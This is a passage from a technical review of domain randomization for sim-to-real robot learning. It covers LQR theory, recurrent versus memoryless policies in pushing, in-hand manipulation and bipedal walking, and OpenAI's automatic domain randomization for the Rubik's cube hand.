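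The restriction to one fixed rule is a choice that simplifies the mathematics. Fujinami and colleagues (2026) also studied rules that use a window of recent states, as in their example of a system whose state either keeps or flips its sign. They lengthened the window gradually during training. These controllers performed better and were easier to optimize than the other kinds of controller with memory that they tried. The rules are still linear, so they are far from the best history-dependent policy.

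The 2025 study of data efficiency is more favourable to hedging. It assumes that engineers run $N$ experiments on the real system, then estimate $A$ and $B$ and the uncertainty of those estimates. Fujinami and colleagues compared three ways to use this information. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control guards against the worst system consistent with the data, and domain randomization minimizes the average cost over all such systems.

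With enough data, the extra cost due to uncertainty falls in proportion to $1/N$ for all three methods. For certainty equivalence and domain randomization, it falls at the best rate that any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. The upper bound that Fujinami and colleagues proved for robust control is higher. Roughly speaking, the bound for domain randomization adds up the errors in different directions, while the bound for robust control multiplies the largest error by the number of unknown parameters. With three parameters whose errors contribute 10, 1 and 1, the totals are 12 and 30. They suspect that robust control really is less efficient, but they haven't proved it.

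In simulations of a three-dimensional system, repeated 500 times, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As the data increased, domain randomization improved faster than robust control. The theory doesn't yet explain domain randomization's advantage when data is scarce.

Hedging loses little performance here because the randomization range shrinks as data accumulates. Experiments on the real system provide most of the information about its dynamics before the controller runs, so the controller has little left to learn.

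### Is the real world in the simulated set?

Chen and colleagues assume that one of the simulated worlds matches the real one exactly. This assumption fails for real robots whenever the simulator leaves out an effect that no setting of friction or mass can fully make up for.

If the real world is missing from the set, the elimination policy still discards candidates until one is left, then commits to it. The theorems don't limit how much worse the policy can perform as a result. Fujinami and colleagues list this as an open question and note that tolerance of such modelling errors is a key explanation for domain randomization's success in robotics.

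In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) write that, to their knowledge, all known limits on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomization require a finite set of actions. They trained controllers to swing up and balance a pendulum on a motorized cart, where the actions are continuous because the motor accepts any voltage between −10 and 10.

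This is true of Chen and colleagues' theorems but too broad as a general statement. The linear quadratic results allow any real-valued input and bound how much a domain-randomized controller loses on the true system, but they rely on data from that system, and Xu and Tran were interested in transfer without any. The linear results also don't cover nonlinear tasks such as swinging up a pendulum.

The finite-action condition may matter less than it seems. Neither of Chen and colleagues' upper limits grows with the number of actions, so rounding the voltage to a very fine scale would satisfy the condition with little downside. The number of worlds and the need to recover from mistakes are more serious obstacles.

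### Does training find the best policy?

The other assumption is that training reaches the optimum. For fixed linear rules, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* that policy gradient finds the best rule for a sample of systems, provided that the systems are similar enough. Policy gradient repeatedly changes the rule in the direction that lowers the average cost fastest.

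The proof requires the simulators to be almost identical. In the one-dimensional example with $A=1.05$, the values of $A$ could differ by only about $10^{-17}$, so the proof covers almost none of the variation that engineers would use. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the method may work well with much larger differences.

Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, analysed a different method, which computes how the current rule performs in each sampled system, then moves part of the way towards a rule that would be better on average. They proved that, with small enough steps, the average cost keeps falling and every system stays stable. The method has to start from a rule that stabilizes all of the systems, so such a rule must exist.

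Their proof guarantees only that the method approaches rules that no small change can improve to first order. To show that it finds the best rule, they must also assume that the slope of the cost is steep wherever the rule is far from optimal. They tried the method on a model of an inverted pendulum, using 50 versions with mass and length varied by up to 25% either way, and it moved towards the best rule from both starting points they show.

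No comparable proof covers large neural networks with memory, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. In *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks. At each step the network received its last action, its last reward and the new observation, and it kept its memory across several episodes of the same task. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the weights slowly over many tasks to produce a network that could learn a new task quickly using only its memory. This is a form of meta-learning, which OpenAI later claimed had emerged in its Rubik's cube hand.

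The tasks included slot machines with unknown payouts, small random decision problems and a maze seen through a simulated camera. On most of the slot machine tasks, the networks did about as well as strategies designed by theorists. On the hardest, with 50 machines and 500 pulls, they did worse than the Gittins index, a classical strategy that is optimal for a closely related problem. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that strategy, so it was capable of the better behaviour but hadn't learned it through reinforcement learning.

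Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, directly compared recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal behaviour. They chose tasks simple enough to calculate that behaviour, including predicting draws from an unknown distribution and choosing between slot machines. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal solution.

They also compared the internal workings of the trained network and the optimal solution. They learned a mapping between the network's memory and the quantities that the optimal solution tracks, and found that, to a good approximation, one system could continue from the other's translated state and produce similar outputs. So a trained network can learn to carry the information that Bayes' rule requires without having the rule programmed into it. In these tasks, though, a few running totals are enough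 to summarize everything the agent has seen, which is far simpler than tracking the friction, mass and delays of a robot in contact with an object.

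## Real-robot trials with randomized images and randomized physics

Early trials on real robots showed that domain randomization works, but most recorded only whether the robot completed its task. In the physics experiments, policies with memory transferred better than policies without it, but memory can help a policy in ways other than identifying the current physics.

### Locating objects and open space

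Tobin and colleagues trained a separate network for each of eight simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube. Each network received one webcam image and output the position of its shape on the table. They tested the networks on 480 photographs they took of a real table, 60 for each shape. The shape was alone in a third of the photographs, had other objects around it in another third, and had other objects around it and was partly hidden in the rest.

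The average error was about 1.5 cm on the photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. The networks were still accurate enough on real images for grasping. A robot used two of them to pick their shapes out of clutter and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts.

Because the simulator gave every object a random texture, the networks could not use colour to find the target and had to rely on size and shape. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. The networks learned to ignore only what had varied in training. Those trained without clutter had an average error of 1.5 cm when the target was alone and 7.2 cm when other objects surrounded it. With clutter in training, the average error among other objects was 1.8 cm.

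Sadeghi and Levine's drone used a network that divided each camera image into a 41-by-41 grid and estimated how safely the drone could fly towards each cell. The drone flew 164 metres with 6 collisions in one university building, and 55 metres with 4 collisions in another that had narrower corridors and glossy walls. With a simpler network that only detected open space ahead, it collided 13 times in the first building and 7 times in the second over similar distances. But Sadeghi and Levine had trained that network on randomized images too, so the comparison measured the benefit of reinforcement learning rather than of randomization.

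A separate test of randomization used 620 images of real hallways taken with a depth camera. Networks had to mark which parts of each image were open space. The network trained with random textures and lighting did better than one trained in the same nine simulated hallways with fixed textures, and better than one trained on a realistic 3D scan of a hallway in one of the test buildings.

Sadeghi and Levine conclude that random rendering makes what the network learns invariant to the appearance of surfaces. The results fit that conclusion, though a direct test would change a surface and check whether the network's output stayed the same. The invariance also had limits. During one flight, the drone flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway. The training hallways had no such doors.

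In 2019, OpenAI measured how randomization affected the vision network for its Rubik's cube hand. The network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three camera images taken at the same moment.

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 6.52° | 7.81° | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm |
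| Not randomized | 3.95° | 128.83° | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |

The network trained without randomization estimated the real cube's orientation no better than random guessing, which would be off by about 126 degrees on average. In simulation, it was about 2.6 degrees more accurate than the network trained with randomization, but randomization made the network usable on the real cube.

None of these networks has a memory, so they can't combine evidence from several images or detect that their last answer was wrong. They can still respond to conditions visible in the current image, for instance by using shadows to locate the light. If a network works in an unfamiliar room, it must be ignoring the differences, inferring them from the current image, or hedging.

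### Why camera position is different from texture

A network can ignore an object's colour when locating it, because colour doesn't affect where the object is, but it has to allow for the camera's position. If the camera moves 5 cm to the left, the object appears in a different part of the image although it hasn't moved on the table.

Tobin and colleagues moved the simulated camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box and tilted it slightly. Without this variation, the average error for a target on its own rose from 1.3 cm to 2.0 cm. Two explanations fit these figures. The network may have learned to estimate the camera's position from visible cues such as the edges of the table, or it may have learned to give answers that were roughly right for every camera position in the box, which would be hedging.

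When the viewpoint varies a lot, one image may not be enough to choose the right movement. Sadeghi, Toshev and colleagues (2017), in *Sim2Real View Invariant Visual Servoing by Recurrent Control*, therefore used a recurrent network to guide a robot arm to an object seen from an unknown viewpoint. The network can adapt in context, using its memory of past movements to infer how its actions affect what the camera sees. If a command meant to bring the arm closer moves it away from the object in the image, the next command can correct for that. To transfer the controller to a real robot, Sadeghi and colleagues also adapted its visual layers, so the transfer didn't depend on randomization alone.

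Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, compared appearance and geometry directly. They used a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained it to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as stacking two bowls and pressing a bell, then tested it on a real robot without further training. The table shows success rates averaged over the five tasks. Each row is based on 1,560 real trials.

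| What varied between training episodes | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distracting objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The changes in geometry were small, at most 3 cm for the table and 1 cm for the camera. The real tests varied the background, lighting, clutter and objects, yet varying the geometry in training helped more than varying the appearance. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between the model's visual input and its movements. A policy that didn't adjust for the table's height would close its gripper too high or too low. Another, simpler reason may be that changing the table's height, unlike changing the background, changes the movements in the demonstrations, so the model's 100 examples cover a wider range of movements.

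The model chooses each short sequence of movements from its current observation, so these gains didn't come from remembering earlier images. Redrawing the camera position at every frame, instead of once per episode, raised average success from 21% to 27%. This would prevent a policy with memory from learning the camera's position during the episode. A policy without memory can't do that anyway, and the redrawing gives it many more distinct images from the same demonstrations.

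Good transfer doesn't always require randomization. Jin and colleagues also trained a slightly modified model by reinforcement learning in a simulator with no randomization, and its success rate on the real robot rose from 5.6% to 33.4%. Adding randomization raised the rate to 42.8%.

Jin and colleagues tried a simulator with almost no friction and about one two-hundredth of normal gravity. Restoring normal physics improved success on real robots, but by less than better rendering did. This may be because the tasks mostly involved reaching and gripping. Accurate physics matters more when a robot has to slide an object, turn it between its fingers or keep its own balance.

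### Pushing a puck

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, a seven-joint arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. The policy observed the positions and velocities of the joints and the puck, and chose new joint angles about 25 times a second. It received a penalty of 1 at every step until the puck reached the target.

The main policy was recurrent and also received its own previous action. It learned with the help of a value network, which predicts future reward. The training method uses these predictions to identify actions that turned out better than expected. Peng and colleagues gave the value network the true values of the randomized parameters, so its predictions could account for a heavy puck, for example. The policy never received these values, and the robot doesn't need the value network after training.

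Peng and colleagues compared the recurrent policy with a memoryless one, with a policy that received the last eight states and actions, and with a memoryless policy trained without randomization.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Eight-step history | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Memoryless | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
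| Memoryless, no randomization | 0.51 | 0.0 | 10 |

The memoryless policy succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials when trained with randomization and in none of 10 when trained without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence that memory helps is weaker. The recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 real trials, and the policy with an eight-step history succeeded in 14 of 20. If the recurrent policy were no better than the memoryless one, a gap as large as the one between them would still occur by chance about one time in six. If it were no better than the policy with the eight-step history, a gap as large as theirs would occur about one time in seven.

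Peng and colleagues also retrained the recurrent policy with one source of variation removed at a time:

| Training | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | 0.89 | 28 |
| Fixed mass of arm segments | 0.64 | 22 |
| Fixed puck friction | 0.48 | 27 |
| Fixed time between actions | 0.29 | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 0.25 | 12 |

The two largest drops came from fixing the timing and removing the sensor noise, the two settings that changed at every step. Much of the benefit of randomization in this task therefore came from variation that the policy could learn little about.

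Friction and mass stayed fixed during each episode, so a policy could have inferred them. Training without varying them also reduced success, but that doesn't show that the policy inferred them. A hedging policy would also succeed less often, because training with a single friction value lets it rely on a strategy that works only at that value.

In another test, Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which reduced friction and changed how the puck touched the table. The recurrent policy succeeded 91% of the time, about the same as without the packet. They took this as evidence that the policy could adapt to changes in contact. But the policy saw the puck's position at every step and had about eight seconds to correct its pushes, so simple feedback might have been enough. They report no trials of the memoryless policy with the packet, and their measure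 of success doesn't show whether later pushes suited the puck better than earlier ones.

### Turning a block in a robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made the same comparison on a harder task. A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to a series of target orientations, up to 50 in a row. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the block or took more than 80 seconds to reach one target. The simulator varied the block's size and mass, friction, joint damping, motor strength and other properties. It also added delays, small random forces and brief losses of tracking.

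The recurrent policy reached a median of 13 targets over 10 real trials. A memoryless policy reached 3, or 3.5 when its value network, which guides training, had memory. Memory therefore helped substantially only when the policy itself had it.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the three policies at different times, and they report that repairs often changed the hand. Such changes could greatly affect the results. When OpenAI reran the same recurrent policy in 2019 on modified hardware, its median was 2, lower than that of either memoryless policy the year before.

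The evidence for randomization is better controlled, because Andrychowicz and colleagues alternated between those policies on the same hand. The median was 13 with full randomization, 2 without varied physics, 2 without the added delays and disturbances, and 0 with no randomization. But to reach the same performance in simulation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience with randomization, compared with about 3 years without it.

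A result in simulation strengthens the case for adaptation. Without randomization, the memoryless policy learned the task as quickly and as well as the recurrent one, so memory was useful only when conditions varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the memoryless policy failed because it couldn't adapt. But randomization also introduced noise, delays and lost tracking, which memory can also help a policy handle.

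They also tried to read the block's size from the recurrent network's memory. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could tell 80% of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average, compared with 50% for guessing. The memory therefore contained information about the block's size, though the network's actions may not have depended on that information.

On the real hand, the memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time. If a push doesn't move the block, a memoryless policy receives almost the same input again and tends to make the same push. A policy with memory can try something else, even if it hasn't identified whether friction or mass caused the problem. The recurrent policy sometimes dropped the block soon after the start. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest it may have misjudged some feature of its environment. Early drops would be expected if the policy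 needs time to adapt, but an awkward starting position could also cause them.

### Walking on two legs

Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, compared policies on Cassie, a two-legged robot that can't stand still without actively balancing. They varied 61 parameters between episodes, covering joint damping, the masses of the robot's parts and the pelvis's centre of mass. They trained ten recurrent and ten memoryless networks with randomization, and the same number without. The two types of network had about the same number of adjustable weights. The researchers then measured how long each policy could keep the robot walking, up to 40 seconds.

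| Policy | Average time, varied simulations | Average time, real robot | Full 40 seconds on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, no randomization | 14.8 s | 12.3 s | 1 of 10 |
| Recurrent, no randomization | 23.5 s | 11.7 s | 2 of 10 |
| Memoryless, randomization | 22.1 s | Not tested | Not tested |
| Recurrent, randomization | 40.0 s | 40 s | 10 of 10 |

Testing ten separately trained networks gives better evidence than testing one repeatedly, because a single training run can be lucky. The difference between 2 and 10 successes leaves little doubt that randomization helped the recurrent policies on the real robot. Without randomization, memory didn't help on the robot, although policies with memory had earned much higher reward in training. Siekmann and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent networks overfitting to details of one simulator that weren't true of the robot.

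The real trials lack the most useful comparison. The memoryless policies trained with randomization shook so badly that Siekmann and colleagues didn't run them on the robot, for fear of damaging it. They think the wide variation interfered with the memoryless networks' learning. The shaking counts in favour of memory, but it could mean either that these policies needed to adapt or that they never learned to walk properly.

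In simulation, the recurrent policies walked an average of 17.9 seconds longer than the memoryless ones when trained with randomization, and 8.7 seconds longer when trained without it. Memory's advantage was therefore about twice as large with randomization, and possibly larger, since walking times were capped at 40 seconds. About half of the advantage appeared without randomization, so adaptation learned from randomization can't account for all of it.

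Siekmann and colleagues also trained a separate network to estimate the physical parameters from the recurrent networks' memory. As a control, which Andrychowicz and colleagues don't report, they did the same for recurrent networks trained without randomization. For most parameters, randomization made no difference to the accuracy of the estimates. The exception was the forward-backward position of the pelvis's centre of mass, which they had varied most aggressively. Its average error was 1.8 mm for networks trained with randomization and 3.0 mm for those trained without it.

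Siekmann and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of strategies, in which the policies learned to tolerate different masses and damping without estimating them, but had to estimate the centre of mass because no single way of walking worked for its whole range. This fits the theory but remains an interpretation, because the two groups of networks walked differently and so their memories recorded different experiences. The researchers also didn't alter the estimate inside a network to see whether its steps changed.

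### Other reasons why memory might help

Memory can help a control policy in several ways. In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained recurrent policies on separate tasks that required combining noisy sensor readings, identifying a system's parameters, or remembering something for a long time. Only the second is implicit system identification. The puck, block and walking experiments compare policies with and without memory, so any useful function of memory could produce the difference.

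The policy for the robot hand received no velocities, but with memory it could have estimated how fast the block was moving by comparing successive observations of its position. This is unlikely to be the main reason memory helped, because the memoryless policy did just as well in the simulator without randomization, where it had no velocities either. The pushing and walking policies received velocities directly.

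**Filtering noise.** A policy with memory can average several readings, which gives a more accurate position than the latest reading alone. It can also remember where an object was when tracking briefly fails. This could have helped with the puck and the block, since both simulators added sensor noise and the block's also interrupted the tracking. In the puck task, removing the noise from training reduced real success more than any other change. Noise filtering is a weaker explanation for the walking results, because the only varied parameters Siekmann and colleagues list are masses, damping and centre of mass.

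If a command takes effect late, the current observation doesn't yet show its result. A policy that remembers its recent commands can allow for them, while a memoryless policy may send the same correction twice and overshoot. Memory can therefore help even if the delay is the same in every simulated world and the policy has nothing to identify. Muratore and colleagues report that randomized simulators often include random delays and noise, so the same difficulty affects many other comparisons.

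A recurrent network may simply be easier to train and so find a better solution. In the walking experiment, recurrent networks earned more reward even in a single unvaried simulator. Siekmann and colleagues suggest that memory may make it easier to learn a repeating movement like walking. But none of their recurrent policies could walk on the real robot without an input marking the time within each stride, although a network with memory should in principle be able to track that time itself.

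The eight-step history in the puck experiment helps to separate these explanations. Eight steps cover about a third of a second, long enough to smooth out noise and allow for the simulator's delays, whose random part averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds. But that is too short to retain the result of a push made two seconds earlier. If the recurrent policy learned about the puck from early pushes and used that knowledge in later ones, it should have clearly outperformed the eight-step policy.

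On the real robot, the recurrent policy scored 0.89 and the policy with the shorter memory scored 0.70, though with so few trials the gap may be chance. In simulation, where each policy had 100 trials and the physics changed every time, the scores were 0.91 and 0.87. Adaptation should have been especially valuable there, yet the longer memory added very little. Either a third of a second of contact is enough to learn what matters about the puck, or most of the benefit of memory in this task comes from something other than learning the physics.

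## Automatic domain randomization and the Rubik's cube hand

After training a robot hand to turn a block, OpenAI moved on to a harder object, the Rubik's cube. Its engineers worked from the idea that a policy with memory will learn to adapt if its training worlds vary enough. To produce that variety, they used automatic domain randomization (ADR), which starts from a single simulated world and widens the range of each setting as long as the policy keeps performing well. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the result, a robot hand that could sometimes solve the cube using a policy trained only in simulation.

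### The hand and the cube

The robot was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, the same model as in the block-turning work, and the policy controlled 20 joints. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and the vision network estimated the cube's position and orientation.

The policy also needed the rotation angle of each of the cube's six faces. In most experiments, these angles came from sensors inside a commercial "smart" cube, which the engineers had rebuilt to measure them with an average error of about 6 degrees. In other experiments, the vision network also estimated the face angles, using a cube without sensors. The engineers cut a corner off each centre sticker on that cube, because a plain square sticker looks the same after every quarter turn.

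Kociemba's algorithm, a standard solver, computed the sequence of moves that would solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping it. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought a different face to the top.

The policy, a recurrent network with about 14 million weights, adjusted the hand's joints 12.5 times a second. It earned reward for progress towards each move, plus 5 points for completing it, and lost 20 points for dropping the cube. As in the puck experiment, a separate value network received the exact state of the simulation during training. Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and about 29,000 CPU cores and gave the policy roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

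### The limited-capacity hypothesis

Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that enough variety would force the policy to learn during each episode. A network has limited capacity, so with enough worlds it can't memorize a solution for each one and would have to learn a general procedure for adjusting its behaviour to the world it is in. They called this emergent meta-learning. He and Xu, by contrast, list ADR under robust training, which aims for a model that tolerates variation.

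A network with limited capacity could still hedge, because a single cautious strategy needs much less capacity than thousands of special-purpose ones. A network with unlimited capacity would still have to adapt to use its memorized solutions, because it would first need to find out which one applied. Capacity therefore has more to do with how a policy adapts than with whether it does, since it affects whether the policy looks up an answer or follows a general procedure.

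A footnote in OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), adds the premise that there is "no single robust policy that works under all randomizations". This premise does rule out hedging, but its truth depends on the task and the randomization ranges. It is false in the invented pushing task, where a medium push works tolerably on both surfaces. It is closer to true for the system whose state either keeps or flips its sign, because no memoryless linear rule can stabilize both versions.

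### How ADR works

ADR repeats a short cycle throughout training:

1. Start with one simulated world, using settings calibrated on the physical robot. The lower and upper edges of each parameter's range are both at the calibrated value, so nothing varies yet.
2. Draw a world at random from the current ranges. Half the time, simply train the policy in it.
3. The other half of the time, pick one parameter and fix it at the lower or upper edge of its range. Leave the other parameters as drawn, run the policy, and record how many moves it completes, up to 50.
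4. When an edge has 240 results, average them and clear the list. If the average is at least 20, move that edge outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move the edge inward by 0.02. Otherwise, leave it where it is.

The steps of 0.02 are in ADR's own units, which the simulator converts into physical ones. For cube size, a value of $\lambda$ gives an edge length of $5.7\,e^{0.15\lambda}$ cm, so $\lambda = 0$ is the normal size.

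Suppose $\lambda$ currently ranges from −0.10 to 0.14, which gives cubes 5.62 to 5.82 cm wide. Over 240 episodes with the largest cube, the policy averages 23 successes. This is above 20, so the upper edge moves from 0.14 to 0.16, and the largest cube is now 5.84 cm wide. With the smallest cube, the policy averages 14 successes, so the lower edge stays at −0.10. If it had averaged 8, the lower edge would have moved in to −0.08, and the smallest cube would have grown to 5.63 cm.

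By the end of training, the simulated cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, about 50 steps in each direction. Their mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

ADR can widen the ranges only of parameters that the simulator has. To imitate effects the simulator left out, Akkaya and colleagues mixed the policy's commands with the output of a small neural network with random weights. They drew new weights for each episode and let ADR control the strength of the disturbance. In tests of transfer between simulators, these random networks worked better than networks trained to make the task difficult. Because the weights stayed fixed during an episode, a policy with memory could in principle learn how the network was distorting its commands.

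ADR also gives some reason to expect that hedging will eventually fail. If a policy can succeed by hedging, its scores at the edges stay high and the ranges widen until hedging is no longer good enough. After that, the ranges stop growing unless the policy finds a better strategy, which might be adaptation. But the standard for widening a range is lenient, since an edge moves outward once the policy averages 20 successes out of 50. The ranges can therefore keep widening while the policy performs far below the best possible level.

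### Measuring the variety

Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of training by its ADR entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of randomized parameters, and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the lower and upper ends of the range for parameter $i$. The formula averages the natural logarithms of the range widths. The result is in nats per dimension, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

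Doubling one parameter's range adds $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, to the sum, regardless of the original width. With 50 parameters, this would raise the average by 0.693 / 50, or about 0.014. Doubling all 50 ranges would raise it by 0.693. A negative value means the typical width is less than 1 in ADR's units, as *EigenDEXplore* (2026) explains.

Entropy measures how wide the ranges are, not how much the policy needs to adapt. Doubling the range of a parameter that hardly affects the task raises entropy as much as doubling the range of friction. Doubling the range of sensor noise that changes at every step also raises it by the same amount, even though such noise gives the policy nothing to identify.

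### Turning a block

Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on the block-turning task from 2018. They gave each policy 10 trials on the real hand and 500 in simulation. The simulated trials used manually set randomization ranges similar to those from 2018.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
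| Manual randomization | 13.8 days | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | Longer, at larger scale | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | Longer, at larger scale | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The manual randomization policy and the large ADR policy are the fairest to compare because they had the same training time, network and training settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the ADR policy achieved about five times as many successes on the real hand. The 10 results for each policy overlap so little that luck in the trials is unlikely to explain the difference.

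However, the engineers had tuned the manual ranges for the 2018 hand and didn't retune them after changing the hardware. The original 2018 policy averaged 18.8 successes on that hand, more than the large and XL ADR policies averaged in 2019. The comparison therefore shows that ADR can replace months of manual tuning, but not that it beats manual ranges tuned for the same hand.

### Starting narrow

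ADR reaches wider ranges than ordinary randomization and widens them gradually. To test the effect of gradual widening, Akkaya and colleagues trained block-turning policies from scratch with fixed ranges, taken from ADR's small, medium, large and XL stages. They trained each policy for as long as a new ADR run.

In simulated tests, the policy trained with ADR reached a high score much sooner than any policy trained with fixed ranges. Policies with wider fixed ranges took longer to learn. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that learning from scratch would be impossible if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, because the policy would get too little reward to learn from.

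Gradually widening the randomization ranges therefore makes the task easier to learn, whether the policy ends up hedging or adapting. The experiment measured only success in simulation, so it does not show which strategy the policies learned.

### Solving the cube

Each trial began with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble by following a fixed sequence of moves. This is as hard for the hand as solving the cube, because the reverse sequence needs the same number of turns and flips. The sequence was a fair scramble, produced with the official software for cube competitions, and took 43 moves (26 face turns and 17 flips). If the hand completed the scramble, it continued by reversing the sequence. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one move, or completed 50 moves.

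| Policy | Source of face angles | Mean successes | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual randomization | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, XL | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, XXL | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, XXL | Vision alone | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

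OpenAI announced that the robot solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles. The 60% is the share of trials in which the hand completed at least half of the scramble, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 face turns. Both figures come from trials using a cube with built-in sensors. With vision alone, the hand never completed the full scramble.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of these rates. Completing two full scrambles in 10 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. One trial of the best policy ended after 42 moves, one short of the full scramble, and two of the six that reached the halfway mark of 22 moves ended there.

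After about two weeks of training with the same computing power, the policy trained with manual randomization averaged 1.8 successes on the cube and the ADR policy averaged 3.8, a small difference that could be due to chance. The large improvement came only with the months-long runs.

### Wider ranges, more training or better hedging

In both tasks, policies trained on wider ranges transferred better, but they usually had more training too. The small, medium and large block policies were snapshots of one training run at different times, so they are not three independent tests of range width. The XL and XXL policies trained for longer still, with about four times the computing power. During the months of training, the engineers also changed the simulator, the training settings and the network's design. When they changed the design, they trained the new network to imitate the old one instead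 of starting again.

Improving the simulator also made a large difference. On a simplified cube with only two turning faces, a policy trained in the original simulator averaged 4.8 face turns over 10 real trials, while one trained in a simulator that modelled the hand's joints more accurately averaged 14.3.

Even if wider ranges caused all of the improvement, the success counts wouldn't show that the policy had learned to adapt. Training on wider ranges can instead make a policy better at hedging, for instance by teaching it a grip that is secure whether or not the fingers are slippery. Wider ranges are also more likely to include a simulated world close to the real hand, which helps both hedging and adaptive policies.

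The vision network is a useful comparison because it has no memory and so cannot adapt during an episode. Akkaya and colleagues trained it with ADR too, and it also transferred better at stages with wider ranges. Between the narrowest and widest ADR stages, its average error on real images fell from 8.9 to 7.5 degrees for the cube's orientation and from 16.6 to 13.8 degrees for the angle of the top face. These stages also differed in training time, so the wider ranges may not explain all of the improvement.

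Speed doesn't settle the question either. The average time per success on the real block fell from 32 seconds with manual randomization to about 5 seconds with the XXL policy. One might expect the opposite if wider ranges had made the policies more cautious. But the average includes time spent stuck, and a better hedger would get stuck less often.

To find out whether the policy was adapting, Akkaya and colleagues had to disturb it during simulated episodes and probe its memory.

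### What later projects did with ADR

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, brought the method to a four-fingered Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. Their recurrent policy trained on eight graphics processors and turned a cube to a series of target orientations using cameras alone. They tested their best ADR policy and a policy with manual ranges on three days each, with 10 trials a day. The daily averages were 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes for ADR, and 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0 for manual ranges. The ADR policy had also trained for longer, 60 hours against 34.

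The ADR policies tended to "cage" the cube with their fingers, which hid the letters that the cameras used to track it. The best policy with manually set ranges moved a little more smoothly and naturally. Caging looks like hedging, since a firm enclosure is useful whatever the cube's friction. But Handa and colleagues report this difference as an informal observation, and a policy could cage the cube and still adapt its finger movements to the friction.

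In the same project, ADR widened the object's friction range from 0.3–0.9 times normal to 0.01–1.6 times normal. It also raised the maximum chance of a delay in the cube's reported position from 5% to 47% per step, and the maximum noise added to each action twelvefold. The wider friction range favored adapting, while the extra delays and noise favored hedging.

Handa and colleagues also found that policies trained with the same randomization ranges but different random seeds varied considerably in how well they worked on the real hand. The 2019 cube comparisons used a single training run for each condition, so some of the differences between policies may be due to luck in training, which more trials of the same policies wouldn't reveal.

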